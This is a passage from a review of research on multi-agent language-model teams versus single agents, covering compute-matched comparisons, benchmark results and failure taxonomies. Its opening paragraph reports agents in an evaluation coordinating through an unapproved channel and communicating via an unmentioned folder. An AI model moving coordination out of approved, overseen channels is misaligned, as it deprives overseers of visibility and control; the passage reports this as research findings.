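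Eichhorn and colleagues also varied how many functions the agents had in common and how many tests they could run. The models that learned from one another posted more when they shared more functions, and least when they had the most tests. Research on human social learning predicts this pattern, because other people's findings are more useful when they are relevant and when learning alone is harder. A further experiment replaced the board with a folder that the prompt never mentioned, containing a note in which a fictitious agent asked for data. Some agents communicated there too. Outside such experiments, METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research found that agents in an evaluation had coordinated through an unapproved channel, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

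### Do agents specialise on their own?

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) describes agents that choose their own roles. Eight of them produced 5,006 different role names during the tests, but an agent can invent a name without changing what it does, so the count doesn't show that they did different work. Agents also sometimes sat out a task. In one experiment where they acted in sequence, 38 of the 60 agents that contributed nothing had chosen to withdraw, though a figure caption gives the voluntary share as 38%, which would be about 23. Quality was higher than when a coordinator decided which agents to exclude (0.875 against 0.767), but the two groups also organised the rest of the work differently. Weaker models withdrew too often and left parts of tasks undone.

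In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) measured what agents did, regardless of their assigned roles. A planner, an executor and a reviewer, all running on the same model, solved competition maths and science problems. In a second version, Yang and colleagues removed the roles and gave all three agents the same prompt, keeping the order of turns and the number of calls the same. Most of the specialisation disappeared, and each agent offered its own answer. The new prompt asked them to do this, so it left little room for specialisation to develop unprompted. The accuracy of the first answer didn't fall.

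The team without roles recovered from a wrong first answer more often than the team with roles in all five combinations of model and benchmark. An evaluator that knew the solution told each team whether it had failed and gave a hint. Yang and colleagues traced the difference to the reviewer rather than to freer collaboration. The reviewer often refused to approve an answer, so the team with roles submitted less and got feedback from the evaluator less often. When they compared runs with equal numbers of evaluator verdicts, the difference in recovery was 0.009, with an interval that included zero. In an exploratory test on 400 problems, they kept the roles but forced the team to submit an answer in every cycle, and recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from more frequent checks against a known answer, which few tasks outside a benchmark can provide.

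## Comparisons with one agent at equal compute

Most of the teams in the earlier sections used more compute than the single agent they were compared with, so their gains may come from the extra compute rather than from dividing the work. A fair comparison gives both the same compute limit.

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), in which five agents answer a question and then debate it. Averaged over 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, the debate was more accurate than a single answer (71.5% against 67.0%) but less accurate than a majority vote over the five agents' initial answers (74.7%). The vote also used less compute, since every debate begins by producing those answers.

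### What a matched budget means

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that a comparison could hold equal: thinking tokens (the text a model generates while reasoning, before its answer), total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools or checkers. No comparison can equalise all six, so a claim about "equal compute" has to name the resource. For example, three agents working in parallel finish sooner than one agent doing the same work in sequence, but they use extra tokens because each one reads the task description separately.

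A comparison can be informative even if the budgets are unequal. If a single agent does as well as a team on the same budget or a smaller one, the team has shown no advantage. But a comparison can show that the team is better only if the single agent had at least as large a budget, so a single agent losing with a third of the team's tokens is very weak evidence for the team.

A fair baseline can also be larger than it looks. Suppose one answer costs $c$ tokens of prompt and $\ell$ tokens of reply. In a debate with $K$ agents and $T$ rounds, each agent rereads the prompt in every round and, from the second round on, also reads the other agents' latest messages. The number of independent answers that would cost the same is

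$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,\frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

A debate with five agents, three rounds, a 700-token prompt and 200-token replies uses as many tokens as about 24 answers from a single agent ($k \approx 24$). A vote over five answers would use roughly a fifth of the debate's tokens.

Systems with the same step limit can use different amounts of compute. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) ran seven configurations on ten benchmarks with GPT-4.1 under common step limits, and token use differed because the designs made different numbers of calls. The best way to use a single agent's compute budget also varies. In Anchan and Sen's model, many parallel attempts eventually beat one long attempt if failures shared by all attempts are rarer than the errors one agent would still make no matter how long it thinks.

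### Six benchmarks and five designs

Kim and colleagues compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The figures here come from the latest preprint, which covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design.

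The teams had three working agents each:

- In the independent team, the agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them.
- In the orchestrator team, an orchestrator gave out work for up to five rounds and checked what came back.
- In the debate team, the agents exchanged messages directly for three rounds.
- The hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents.

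Finance Agent contains questions that a junior analyst would research in company filings and news. Workbench contains office tasks with 16 tools, and BrowseComp-Plus contains questions whose answers are spread over several web pages. In PlanCraft, an agent crafts items in Minecraft. In SWE-bench Verified it repairs real software, and in Terminal-Bench it carries out command-line tasks. The table gives average success rates, with changes relative to one agent in brackets.

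| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | Orchestrator, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | Debate, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Workbench | 62.9% | Debate, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Orchestrator, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
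| PlanCraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%. This average combines very large gains and losses, and almost all of the gains came from one benchmark, Finance Agent. Without it, the average would be about −15%. Relative changes also make the gains look larger than the losses. The orchestrator team's +80.8% on Finance Agent is a gain of 28 percentage points, and its −50.3% on PlanCraft, from 56.8% to 28.2%, is a loss of 29 points.

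The teams also took many more turns. Kim and colleagues measure coordination overhead as the extra turns a team takes compared with one agent.

| | One agent | Independent | Debate | Orchestrator | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Coordination overhead | – | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
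| Successes per 1,000 tokens | 67.7 | 42.4 | 23.9 | 21.5 | 13.6 |

The last row can't be a count of whole tasks, because even a perfect agent would complete only about 0.2 tasks per 1,000 tokens at the reported average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. The ratios between designs are still informative. A single agent got about three times as much done per token as the orchestrator team and five times as much as the hybrid team.

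### The crafting job that three agents shared

Kim and colleagues show a PlanCraft task in which the agent has to make a diorite wall. A single agent finishes in three turns. It looks up the recipe, which needs six diorite blocks in two rows of three, moves the diorite into the crafting grid, and crafts the wall.

The orchestrator team split this into three jobs. One agent researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third did the crafting, the only necessary job. Writing and reading messages about the first two jobs used tokens that could have gone into the crafting.

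The steps of this task depend on one another. No agent can craft the wall before the diorite is in the grid, so a second agent had nothing to do in the meantime. The PlanCraft results therefore show that teams can do badly when sequential dependence is high, even over a handful of steps. They do not show whether the loss grows over a hundred steps, and Kim and colleagues list tasks with long-horizon dependencies among those their benchmarks may not represent.

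They also give each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1 and conclude that teams stop outperforming a single agent above roughly 0.40. This threshold is circular, because the score partly depends on how much worse teams did on the benchmark. It also doesn't fit their own data. Finance Agent, where teams gained most, scores 0.407, which is above the threshold and close to the 0.419 of PlanCraft, where teams lost most.

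### What the study held equal

According to the main text, every design had the same total budget of iterations and reasoning tokens. But according to the appendix, the single agent could use at most 10 iterations per task, while the debate team could use 27 and the orchestrator team up to 45 (three agents, three iterations each, five rounds), plus the orchestrator's own calls.

The token figures support the same conclusion. The single agent and the orchestrator team had almost identical success rates, 46.6% and 46.3%, but the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The team must therefore have used about three times as many tokens.

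This strengthens the PlanCraft result, because the teams lost despite having more compute. But the iteration limit could also explain why the orchestrator and debate teams lost. Their members had only three iterations per round, and an agent that runs out of turns halfway through a recipe fails for reasons unrelated to teamwork.

The Finance Agent result becomes weaker. Its questions typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes, and in the published example the single agent searched one source after another from turn three to turn seven without covering enough ground. A limit of ten iterations hurts most on this kind of task. The study didn't test a single agent with 45 iterations, so we can't tell how much of the 28-point gain would remain.

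The agents in the independent team never exchanged a message, yet the team gained 57%, or about 20 of the 28 points. This suggests that most of the benefit came from having three agents search, and the rest from the orchestrator.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for orchestrator teams. These numbers are estimates, based on the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The teams' final error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. In the statistical model below, error amplification had no significant effect of its own.

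### How firm the 45% threshold is

The best-known claim from this study is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Kim and colleagues derived it from a regression, a formula fitted to predict the success rate of each combination. Let $a$ stand for the (logged) number of agents and $p$ for the single agent's success rate, both rescaled so that their averages are zero. The relevant terms are

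$$0.040\,a - 0.236\,a\,p = a\,(0.040 - 0.236\,p)$$

The bracket is negative when $p$ exceeds $0.040/0.236 = 0.17$, so adding agents then lowers the predicted score. Kim and colleagues convert 0.17 into a success rate of about 45%.

Both coefficients are uncertain. The 0.040 coefficient has a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, which includes zero. If we hold the other coefficient fixed, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The conversion is also puzzling, because the single agents averaged 46.6%, and a threshold 0.17 standard deviations above the average should be higher than that.

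The −0.236 coefficient fails both of the study's own robustness checks. Results from the same benchmark tend to be similar, so 260 combinations on six benchmarks amount to fewer than 260 independent results. When Kim and colleagues accounted for this, the p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105. When they instead corrected for testing 19 coefficients at once, it rose to 0.084. The claim that the disadvantage of teams is greatest on tasks with many tools passes the second check (p = 0.026) but not the first (p = 0.205).

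One effect survives both, the positive coefficient on the single agent's success rate alone, and Kim and colleagues present it as confirmation of the threshold. It means that all designs tend to do better on tasks where one agent does better, but it doesn't measure whether adding agents helps less on those tasks.

The rest of the formula adds little. The full formula explains 37.3% of the variation in success rates on combinations left out of the fitting (a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373), while a version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%. The 1.3-point difference is far smaller than the standard deviation of 17 points between the five rounds of cross-validation.

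Kim and colleagues tested the formula in two more ways. It picked the best design for 87% of the left-out combinations. But for three newer models tested on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the hybrid team would win every time, and the hybrid team never did.

In the other test, on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the 45% rule held in 94% of 16 cases. Comparing one agent with the best of the four teams in each case reproduces that figure (15 of 16). This comparison favors the rule because the scores are noisy. With 20 tasks per case, one task is worth five points and a typical confidence interval extends 20 points either way. A single agent that scores low through bad luck will nearly always trail the luckiest of four teams, and one that scores high through good luck will often lead it. When the single agent is compared with the average team instead, the rule holds in 13 of 16 cases.

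Teams plausibly help less when one agent is already good. On BrowseComp-Plus, the best team's lead over a single agent was 3 points with GPT-5.2, which scored 45% alone, and 14 points with both Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which scored 36% and 34% alone. But this evidence doesn't justify using 45% as a cut-off for real projects.

### Equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled only one resource, thinking tokens. They used questions from FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue. Each question requires several facts, and each fact is needed to look for the next. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

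The study compared one agent with five team designs. The sequential design is the most similar to a single agent. A planner breaks the question into ordered steps, a different agent does each step after reading the earlier results, and a last agent writes the answer. The agents doing the steps split the thinking budget equally. In the ensemble design, several agents answer independently and a judge chooses among their answers. The table gives average accuracy over all models and both datasets for three of the five designs.

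| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored higher on average than every team. At 10,000 tokens, it still scored 4 points higher than the sequential team, but debate and the ensemble scored almost as well as the single agent. Only the sequential and subtask-splitting designs still scored clearly lower, so these results are better evidence against splitting a chain of reasoning than against multi-agent teams in general.

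The limit was a maximum, and the teams came much closer to it than the single agent did. On MuSiQue with Qwen3 and a limit of 10,000, the single agent used 1,462 thinking tokens and got 27.1% right, while the ensemble used 6,230 and got 24.5%. This difference in use doesn't weaken the conclusion here, because the single agent scored higher with fewer tokens. With a limit of 1,000, the single agent used 916 tokens and got 26.0% right, while the sequential team used 907 and got 22.9%.

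Teams did better than single agents at the lowest limit on thinking tokens, but some teams exceeded it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a limit of 100, the sequential team used 320 thinking tokens by Google's count and the single agent used 84. Google treats the limit as a guide rather than a hard cap. The Gemini models also wrote less visible reasoning as single agents than as teams under the same limit. Tran and Kiela therefore tried a prompt that asked the single agent to identify ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, this raised accuracy from 33.1% to 35.4% at 1,000 tokens, but it didn't help the other models consistently.

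Debate was the strongest kind of team, and in some settings it beat a single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a limit of 5,000, debate scored 47.0%, compared with 41.9% for the single agent and 45.5% for the single agent with the longer prompt.

Tran and Kiela also argue from the data processing inequality, a theorem about information lost in passing messages, that a single agent should outperform a team as long as it makes good use of everything in its context. To test what happens when it doesn't, they replaced part of Qwen3's reasoning text with random words before it wrote an answer. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the text, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. Real tasks rarely garble an agent's reasoning as badly as the 70% test did. When Tran and Kiela added irrelevant sentences instead, the test that most resembles a cluttered context,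 the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

These questions are dependent, like the crafting tasks in PlanCraft, and also short. Tran and Kiela tested no tasks with tools.

### Separating samples, thinking and coordination

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divides the lead of a team over one quick answer into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\text{vote of } K - \text{one answer}}_{\text{sampling}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{vote of } k - \text{vote of } K}_{\text{extra compute}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{team} - \text{vote of } k}_{\text{coordination}}$$

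Here $K$ is the number of agents and $k$ is the number of independent answers that would together use as many tokens as the team. Only the last part measures what the agents gained from one another.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then reanalyzed the results of nine published studies, including those of Kim and colleagues, Tran and Kiela, and Jwalapuram and colleagues. In 123 comparisons, a team beat one quick answer, but in 53 of these it did not beat a vote over several answers. Against such votes or baselines with matched budgets, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average, and they scored lower on average in each of the eight studies that used these baselines. The ninth study compared accuracy at roughly similar cost and found teams 2 points ahead.

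The nine studies are not a random sample. Six set out to check claims about multi-agent systems sceptically, and one supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. Only two matched a budget, and in those two the average gap was just 1.2 points. Under the statistical model of the pooled results, the next study could also favor teams. So the audit is good evidence that weak baselines inflate the gains from teams, but much weaker evidence about how often teams lose.

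The same work includes a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, five agents debated for three rounds and got 56.7% right with about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers got 58.1% right with about 14,000. The gap in accuracy is within the range of chance, so the debate used more tokens without showing an advantage. All five debating agents ended up with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

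Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then built a task that should favor communication. Five agents choose among four candidates. Each agent sees four shared criteria, which favor the wrong candidate, and two of six private criteria, which favor the right one. The agents can find the answer only by telling one another what they know.

| Set-up | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
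| Random choice | 25.0% |
| Debate with messages from unrelated questions | 24.8% |
| Debate with the agents' own messages | 18.2% |
| Vote of five agents that don't communicate | 7.7% |

The debate beat the vote but did worse than guessing. It also did worse than a debate in which each message came from an unrelated question, which suggests that its advantage over the vote didn't come from the content of the messages. Every agent mentioned all its private criteria in only 6% of cases. The single agent with all the evidence used 777 tokens, while the debate used about 23,600. Agents using this model couldn't make up for the split in evidence by talking, but a stronger model might, so the result doesn't rule out benefits for current systems.

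A simple model in the same work explains how discussion can stop helping. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability $u$, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability $v$. If a share $p$ of the agents start out right, the round changes that share by

$$(1-p)\,u - p\,v$$

The change is negative whenever $p$ exceeds $u/(u+v)$. With invented values of $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.2$, the turning point is 60%, so a group with 70% right answers before a round will have 65% after it. This is a reason to expect a ceiling like the one Kim and colleagues describe, but its level depends on $u$ and $v$, which differ between models and tasks. A reliable outside check, such as running the code, stops agents from giving up right answers, which lowers $v$ and raises the ceiling.

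### AgentVerse and others in one codebase

Even at equal compute, results from two papers are hard to compare if the papers prepare the data or score the answers differently. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) rebuilt more than 20 methods in one codebase, checked each step by step against the original code, and ran them on the same questions with the same settings. The table shows average accuracy over ten benchmarks for some of the general-purpose methods.

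| Method | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 58.9% | 62.1% |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| Vote over several answers | 61.6% | 63.8% |
| AgentVerse | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| DyLAN | 62.0% | 61.5% |
| Debate | 62.4% | 63.6% |
| MAS-GPT | 63.6% | 63.4% |

AgentVerse beat a plain answer by 2.3 points on Llama and trailed it by 0.9 on Qwen. Asking one Llama model to reason step by step closed nearly all of the 2.3-point gap. On Qwen, the vote was the best method in the study. On Llama, the best team was MAS-GPT, in which a trained model writes a new team for each question, and it beat the vote by 2.0 points.

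These runs did not equalise tokens, and the more accurate methods generally used more. In a separate test on hard science questions, Huang and colleagues gradually raised the compute of three methods and found that voting and AgentVerse gave the most accuracy for the compute they used. AgentVerse gained most when it went from three rounds to five. This fits the earlier finding that its loop of evaluation and revision helped more than the discussion among its agents. The rebuilt AgentVerse uses no tools, so these scores don't cover the kind of task on which its designers reported the largest lead.

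The choice of scoring rule mattered more than any of these differences. With Llama on MATH, a set of competition problems, AgentVerse scored 79.0% when a language model extracted the final answer and compared it with the correct one, but 25.6% under a common exact-match rule. Other methods changed rank too. Scoring by a language model agreed with human judgement at least 98% of the time, compared with 65% for the best text-matching rule. Small leads in papers that use different scoring rules may therefore come from how answers are formatted.

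Formatting also caused many of the teams' real failures. AgentVerse's recruiter has to list an exact number of experts in a fixed format, and if it doesn't, the run can end without an answer. Huang and colleagues sorted AgentVerse's errors with Qwen-2.5-14B, a smaller model, and found that format errors made up 57% of them on MATH, 53% on MMLU-Pro and about 22% on the hard science questions. (The shares for the last set add up to 102%, so that figure is approximate.) These format errors happened before the quality of the collaboration could matter. A single agent has fewer formats to get wrong, which gives it an advantage with weaker models, but this advantage may shrink as models follow instructions better.

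### Where teams win

Teams of agents beat a single agent most clearly on tasks whose parts don't depend on one another. In the Finance Agent example, one agent read news and regulatory reports, another studied company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations, all without waiting for one another. The orchestrator then combined their findings. All four team designs beat one agent on this benchmark, and the orchestrator team did so with models from all three developers. It is still unknown how much of the gap a single agent would close with more compute.

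Weak models gained from an orchestrator on software repair. GPT-5 nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the study, solved 1 of 20 SWE-bench tasks alone and 7 with an orchestrator, while the full GPT-5 solved 13 alone and 12 with one. The extra iterations may explain the smaller model's gain, and these are single results from samples of 20. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, however, reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two share a job.

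A team can also beat one agent per token spent, at least on some creative tasks. *CuriousTogether* (2026) divides each score by the number of tokens used. On this measure, groups did better at writing stories and reducing stereotypes in answers, while one agent did better at question answering, where discussion raised accuracy slightly but used many more tokens. The groups' lead is more notable because the measure favors methods that use few tokens, though quality is harder to score on stories than on questions with a known answer.

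Sajjadi Mohammadabadi argues that communication could help if agents hold different evidence, if an outside check filters their changes, or if they run on models that make different mistakes. So far the experiments give only modest support. Mixing Llama with a Qwen model of similar size made the agents' mistakes less alike, but raised the accuracy of a vote by only 0.3 points. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus, orchestrator teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while debate teams scored 2.0 points higher. In an exploratory test of outside checks, debating agents with a program to verify their Python code scored 8.7 points higher than a version with irrelevant messages, but the test had only 80 problems and the interval ran from −1.3 to 18.8 points.

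## What failure traces show

A success rate shows how often a team of agents fails but not why. Researchers therefore read traces of failed runs to identify the kinds of mistakes agents make and the step where a run went wrong. A trace lists every activation in order, with the text each agent wrote, the tools it used and the results that came back. When three agents shared the crafting job in PlanCraft and did worse than one agent, only the traces showed that two of the three had nothing useful to do.

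### Finding the decisive step

Much of this work looks for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Many mistakes aren't decisive. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an agent that misses a fact with one that invents one. A later agent can notice that a fact is missing and look it up, but nobody has a reason to check an invented fact, so it can mislead the team until the end.

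Reading long traces by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model instead. In the two methods that *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes, the model either reads the whole log at once or reads one step at a time, deciding after each whether the decisive error has happened. In both cases it considers a correction without running it. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) lists other approaches, such as ranking agents by how often they appear in failed rather than successful runs, and training a small model on runs in which researchers planted errors.

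These methods usually blame the wrong step. The standard test is Who&When, a set of failed runs in which people marked the decisive error. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) cites a best score of 14.2% for models that read only the log. According to Wang and colleagues, accuracy is about 15% for ten-step traces and nearly zero for traces of about a hundred steps.

Some of the human labels are doubtful too. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of these cases and found 14 uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In seven, the step the annotators blamed contained no clear error. In five, it was unclear which of two agents was at fault. For example, an orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of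 reporting the problem. GPT-5 chose the same step as the annotators in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

### Fourteen failure modes

Cemri and Pan (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classify mistakes without looking for a single decisive one. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three groups. Experts who labelled the same traces separately reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model using the same definitions reached 0.77 against the experts, which made it possible to label far more traces. The current version covers 1,642 traces from seven systems, and the public dataset, *MAD*, lists eight benchmarks and five models.

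| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.35%) | Resetting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
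| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect checks | 9.1% |

One trace can carry several labels, but the shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all labels. Repeated steps account for 15.7% of labels, which does not mean that agents repeated steps in 15.7% of runs.

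They also depend on which systems the researchers sampled. An earlier version of MAST, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes, put the three groups at 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST comes from teams with a shared orchestrator and workspace. Three of its failure modes, repeated steps, lost history and conversation resets, have no counterpart in teams where each agent keeps its own context. These modes account for 20.7% of MAST's labels.

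Cemri and Pan tested whether the labels help repair a system, using ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. Clearer role prompts raised its success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%. Replacing its one-way graph with a cycle, in which the work goes back until a senior agent accepts the reviews, raised it to 40.6%. The test had only 32 tasks, of which the three versions completed 8, 11 and 13, so the gain of five tasks could be chance.

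### Four modes in one small program

The date program from the opening section can illustrate four of these modes with invented runs.

- **Repeated steps.** The tester reports that the program miscounts leap years. The coder sends back the same code, the tester runs the same test, and the exchange continues until the budget runs out.
- **Lost context.** The user asks for dates written with the day first. After thirty messages the system has cut the oldest ones to save space, and the coder, no longer seeing the request, rewrites the program to expect the month first.
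- **Ignored input.** The tester names the faulty line, and the coder replies with tidier formatting and the same faulty line.
- **Stopping too early.** The program passes a test on two dates in the same month, and the orchestrator ends the run before anyone has tried a leap year.

Folding hides some of these failures. The runs with repeated steps and those with ignored input produce the same agent graph as a run in which the tester's report leads to a proper repair.

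### The orchestrator's share of the blame

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, sorted failures by which agents caused them. They built four systems, for research reports, coding, web browsing and question answering over retrieved documents. In each, a GPT-4o orchestrator directed several executors, the agents that do the work. They ran the systems on seven benchmarks and labelled the failures by hand, attributing planning and routing errors to the orchestrator and tool errors to the executors.

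The orchestrator caused 67.7% of failures on average. Its share was highest, at 79.0%, in the document system, where the orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. Its share was lowest, at 63.8%, in web browsing, where executors encountered broken image links and unexpected pages. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many failures they labelled or how well the labellers agreed.

The split also favours the executors for reasons that have little to do with skill. An orchestrator that chooses before every executor's turn makes about half of all the decisions, so it would get about half the blame even if every decision were equally likely to go wrong. It also has to recover from executors' mistakes, so if an executor returns a wrong page and the orchestrator plans badly around it, the visible error is in the orchestrator's planning. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this partly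 explains the high figure.

Their account of why orchestrators fail rests on scheduling entropy, a measure of how unsure the orchestrator is about which agent to call next. If $p_i$ is the probability that it picks executor $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is 0 bits when one executor is certain, 1 bit when two are equally likely, and 2.81 bits when all seven executors in the main experiment are equally likely. Zhu and colleagues model its path over a run as

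$$\bar{H}(t) = A e^{-\gamma t}\sin(\omega t + \phi) + \beta \ln(t+1) + H_0$$

The first term is an oscillation that dies away as the orchestrator explores the task and settles on a plan. The second rises slowly as messages accumulate in its context, and $H_0$ is a constant baseline. On this account, an orchestrator gets into trouble when the accumulated text raises its uncertainty faster than progress on the task lowers it.

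The curve fits the logs closely, but that is weak support for the explanation. Zhu and colleagues fitted six parameters over a window of six steps, so the curve could follow almost any pattern. It also can't hold for long runs. With their estimate of $\beta = 1.37$ for DeepSeek-V3.1, the second term alone passes the 2.81-bit maximum at step seven.

In an experiment in the same work, Zhu and colleagues replaced the executors' reports with correct evidence. The swing $A$ fell from 3.16 to 0.49, and $\beta$ fell from 0.47 to 0.16. Much of the orchestrator's uncertainty therefore came from the executors' reports, so it is harder to blame the orchestrator alone.

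More reasoning by the orchestrator didn't help either. Switching GPT-5 from high to low reasoning cut its token use by about 69% and raised its share of correct steps from 25.1% to 30.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model's own long reasoning crowds out the instructions and reports it should be reading.

### Debates that stay wrong

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied teams whose agents mainly talk to each other. Groups of typically three, five or seven agents answered questions or wrote code over several rounds, and from the second round on they read one another's answers. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong result, and 3,211 of those had more than one round. A language model labelled these using a taxonomy that Pitre and colleagues had built from the traces.

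Recovery failures, in which the group doesn't correct a mistake, appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, and consensus failures, such as agreeing too early, appeared in 83.4%. The first figure is less informative than it seems, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct something. Pitre and colleagues therefore also labelled 500 successful debates, and 91.2% of those contained at least one error.

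| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates. The failed groups differed in what they did after an error, most often keeping a wrong reading of the question after someone had corrected it. Part of this difference may come from the labelling, because the prompt for failed debates was written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successful ones left out the outcome.

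Discussion corrected some wrong answers. Across the six non-coding datasets, the first majority was wrong in about 61% of debates, and the group reached the right answer in a third of those. It abandoned a correct majority in 9% of the other debates. Ethics questions were the only ones where discussion changed more majorities from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Pitre and colleagues also used the same questions to compare set-ups that differed in one feature. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly change the failure rate, and giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. These comparisons are better evidence of causes than the labels are, because the researchers changed the system themselves. Pitre and colleagues excluded software teams and long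 tasks in which agents work through shared files, so the results don't extend to those.

### From a label to a cause

Traces of failed runs alone can't show how often runs with a given mistake fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to both failed and successful runs of another system. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checks appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. If that system failed half the time, a run with this label would have an 83% chance of failing. If it failed one time in ten, the chance would be 34%, even though the failed traces would look the same. With GPT-OSS-120B, the label appeared in 94% of failed runs and half of successful ones, so it was less useful for telling them apart.

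A label on a team's trace does not show that teamwork caused the mistake. Most of MAST's failure modes could occur in a single agent, which can also repeat a step, skip a check or stop too early, as the lone agent often did on AgentVerse's tool tasks. Only withholding information and ignoring another agent's input clearly need a second agent, and together they make up 2.75% of MAST's labels. Teams may still make the other mistakes more often, but showing that would require single-agent traces from the same tasks, labelled in the same way.

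### Repairing the blamed step

Correcting the blamed step and rerunning the task tests a diagnosis directly. DoVer, a system by Ma and colleagues, does this for agent teams run by Magentic-One. It splits the log of a failed run into attempts at each change of plan and proposes one faulty step in each attempt. It then restores everything that came before that step, edits the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to another agent, and continues the run from there. A successful run supports the diagnosis. If the run fails even though the agents carried out the edit faithfully, the diagnosis is probably wrong.

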